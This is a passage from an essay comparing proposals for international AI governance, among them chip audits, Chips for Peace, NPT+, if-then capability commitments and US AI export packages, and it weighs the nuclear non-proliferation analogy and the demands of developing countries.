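Belfield also describes a way to look for secret training runs. An auditor sends a puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a data centre, and a chip that is busy with undeclared work can't solve it in time. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is calculating. If an operator has secretly diverted 1% of its chips and the auditor tests 500, the chance of missing every diverted chip is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Faulty chips would also fail the test, so the auditor would need to follow up before accusing anyone. The test also can't find undeclared data centres, the same gap that Iraq exploited in nuclear inspections.

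Emery-Xu and colleagues propose a looser plan, called NPT+. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises it as limited spread of advanced AI, with norms for its use and a share of the benefits. It would need less intrusive monitoring than the other plans.

The United States is also offering its AI technology to other countries. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped a rule that had sorted countries into tiers for buying chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for keeping some form of tiers, with better treatment for partners such as India, and for using chips to "cut smart deals" with undecided countries. The current American AI Exports Program promotes packages of American AI technology abroad. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Commerce Secretary must find each package to be in the national interest. The programme sells technology subject to security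 conditions, so countries too poor to buy it get little benefit.

| Plan | What it offers | What it demands | How compliance is checked | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Cheaper models, computing, training, cash | Safety rules at home; keeping risky AI from non-members | Inspections, peer review, intelligence | Possible expulsion and loss of chips and software |
| Domestic regulation (Belfield) | Permission for a company to gather many chips | Risk assessments, security, test results | Usage reports, audits, outside tests | Halted training run, sanctions |
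| International AI Agency (Belfield) | Research, access and shared benefits | National rules that meet its standards | Monitoring, later data-centre inspections | Little by itself; loss of chip imports once the next plan exists |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | The right to import advanced chips | Certification by the agency | Chip register, tracking, random audits | No more imports |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | A share in a joint frontier project | Frontier training under common security | Controls at shared sites | Presumably loss of the project's chips |
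| NPT+ | Some advanced AI and a share of benefits | Norms for using it | Lighter monitoring | Presumably loss of the benefits |
| American AI Exports Program | American AI packages, for sale | Controls on data, software and security | Government approval of each package | The government can refuse further exports |

The last column is the weakest part of most of these plans. Losing access to chips matters a great deal to a country with its own AI industry, but a country that only wants help for its clinics has few chips to lose, and cutting it off would mainly hurt patients.

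### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. She defends the comparison against people who dismiss it because the technologies differ. In her view, it can still give writers a vocabulary for rivalry between great powers, show them what failed, and make bold ideas respectable enough to discuss. The Baruch Plan, for example, is a useful warning even if AI chips are unlike nuclear fuel, because governments distrust any scheme that locks in someone else's lead. But her defence is a stronger argument for studying nuclear history than for copying nuclear institutions. The plans in the table do copy those institutions, so the differences between the technologies matter for them.

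Hatz and her co-author identify three difficulties, the first being that AI has no clear equivalent of weapons-grade material. Klyman and Piliero (2024) make the same point in *AI and the A-bomb*, using the example of an AI system that might help a chemist find a new drug and also help a terrorist make a nerve poison, with no separate "mode" for harm. They somewhat overstate how clear the line between peaceful and harmful uses is in nuclear energy, but inspectors can at least measure how far uranium has been enriched, whereas no instrument can measure how dangerous a model is.

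The second difficulty is verification. A test can show that a model can break into a hospital's network, but a test that doesn't find this ability may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Nuclear accounting offers little help, because a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and inspectors would find nothing missing. But Baker, one of the writers in Hatz's review, argues that verification could become about as manageable as in nuclear arms control, provided that inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in time.

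The third is competition. A government that fears losing the lead has trouble promising to slow down or convincing its rivals that it will. Hatz and her co-author also worry that withholding chips could deepen divisions between rival blocs and speed up the race it was meant to slow. India's Param supercomputer was a small example of the same reaction.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) goes further and rejects the whole approach. It argues that AI has uses in every industry and needs no ingredient that a few countries can withhold, as they can plutonium. Smugglers have already moved advanced chips into China, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. The article adds that even a crude nuclear bomb changes a country's position overnight, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. It favors building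 on bodies that already set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

O'Keefe's plan partly answers the first objection because it would cover only models that testing shows to have dangerous capabilities, which would exclude the crop-pest model. On the second objection, Belfield's figures show that chip supply is unusually concentrated today. The article accepts this but predicts that it will be temporary. It also concedes that export controls can provide time, which may be valuable if people use it to repair software. Because AI's value builds gradually, a cut-off does more harm each year to a country that wants to compete, but almost none to one that is content with last year's model.

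The alternative also leaves a gap, because an aviation regulator can check the AI in a cockpit but has no authority over a general model that a gang uses against banks. Klyman and Piliero would instead use norms to restrain behaviour, citing the 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal companies' secrets through hacking. American officials later accused China of breaking that pledge. A norm costs less than an inspectorate and is easier to agree on, but someone still has to notice and respond to violations.

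### If-then commitments

Hatz and her co-author prefer to control dangerous capabilities rather than hardware. Under an if-then commitment, developers agree in advance on a threshold and on the steps they must take if a test shows that a model has crossed it. Until then, they may carry on freely.

Suppose Britain, Kenya and the United States agree on a test in which a model tries, without human help, to break into a copy of a hospital's network. If a new model succeeds in at least half of its attempts, its developer may offer it only to vetted users and only on the developer's own servers. This restriction ends when safeguards keep the success rate for ordinary users below 5%. If a model succeeds in fewer than half of its attempts, its developer can sell access to the general public or publish the weights.

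Whether the limit applies to a model depends heavily on how the testers run the test. With only ten attempts, a model whose true success rate is 60% would score below half about one time in six and avoid the limit. With 100 attempts, that would happen about 2% of the time. The agreement also has to specify which tools the model gets, because a model that fails with a bare command line may succeed with better software. If the developer runs the test itself, it has a reason to choose the bare command line.

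This scheme lets governments agree on the threshold before they know whose model will cross it first. It also gives Kenya a say in rules that would otherwise be settled in Washington and San Francisco. But it doesn't give Kenya models, chips or money. The three governments could deal with that by writing benefits into the "then" part, so that crossing the threshold also obliges the developer to give Kenyan hospitals early access for defence.

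If-then commitments are closer to Chips for Peace than their supporters suggest, since O'Keefe would also test models and restrict only the dangerous ones. The two proposals differ mainly on how to respond when a country ignores the test results. O'Keefe would stop selling it chips, while Hatz and her co-author hope that clear thresholds will make promises more credible, which is a gentler and probably weaker form of pressure.

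### What the supplier can take back

O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a country collect chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. He wants benefits that strengthen a country while it stays in the agreement but are of little use to it if it leaves. These aims conflict, because whatever makes a benefit safe to share also makes the recipient dependent on the supplier.

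Remote access is the safest form of sharing for the supplier, because the supplier can switch it off. The recipient country needs no data centre of its own and gets each improvement immediately. But its hospitals then depend on decisions made elsewhere, as Anthropic's foreign partners found when they lost access to Mythos in June 2026.

Chips give the recipient more freedom than remote access does. A country with its own data centre can choose which models to run and keep its data at home, and the supplier can't easily take the chips back. The supplier can only refuse to send replacements, software updates and spare parts, so the recipient still depends on it, but a cutoff would take time to have an effect. O'Keefe mentions that locks could be built into chips to block certain dangerous uses. If a lock also let the supplier disable the chips remotely, the recipient would be nearly as vulnerable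 to being cut off as with remote access, and would also have paid for a building and a power supply.

Model weights are the hardest kind of access to take back. A recipient that has the weights can run that version of the model without the developer, but it still needs access to chips and depends on the developer for the next version.

Some American advisers see other countries' dependence as an advantage. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended giving other countries access to useful AI applications partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute", meaning computers they control themselves. American officials once reasoned similarly about nuclear fuel. Dependence may well make misuse less likely, but it also gives a cautious government a good reason to look for another supplier.

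A mixed arrangement would reduce the drawbacks for both sides. A health ministry could use the strongest model remotely and keep an open-weight model on local machines as a reserve. Staff could switch to the reserve for one day every few months to check that it works. The supplier could promise 90 days' notice before ending the service for any reason other than misuse. Most of what a clinic needs from AI isn't dangerous, so the supplier gives up little by letting the clinic have its own model for that work.

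### What lower-income countries have asked for

When developing countries discuss this issue, they seldom ask for remote access on someone else's terms. At a summit in Havana in September 2023, the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, rejected "technological monopolies" that hold back their development, and said that countries that dominate information technology should not use that position to contain the progress of others. A club that withholds chips from non-members looks much like what the group objected to, even if the club's purpose is safety.

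The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024 that calls for computing infrastructure, African data sets and trained people. In April 2025 dozens of African governments endorsed a declaration in Kigali that included sovereignty among its principles and proposed an Africa AI Fund, with a target of $60 billion from public, private and charitable sources. Most of that money has yet to be raised, but the declaration shows that these governments want computers located in Africa, a demand that CNAS hoped to reduce.

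India has gone further than most in acting on such aims. By early 2026 its government had arranged for start-ups and researchers to rent about 38,000 privately owned GPUs at a subsidised price of roughly 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. The chips vary in power, so the total can't be compared directly with Isambard's 5,448, but it shows that a lower-middle-income country can run a large public programme. India still buys the chips from American companies, and could lose its supply if export rules changed.

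China has noticed the demand, and in July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The resolution had more than 140 co-sponsors and passed without a vote. China's open-weight models also weaken the bargain O'Keefe proposed, because a country now has to compare what the club offers with what it can already get free. A free model may be good enough for detecting crop disease or translating school lessons, in which case a promise of cheaper frontier models would be worth little. The club would have to offer things nobody can download, such as chips, electricity, trained engineers and a vote on the rules.
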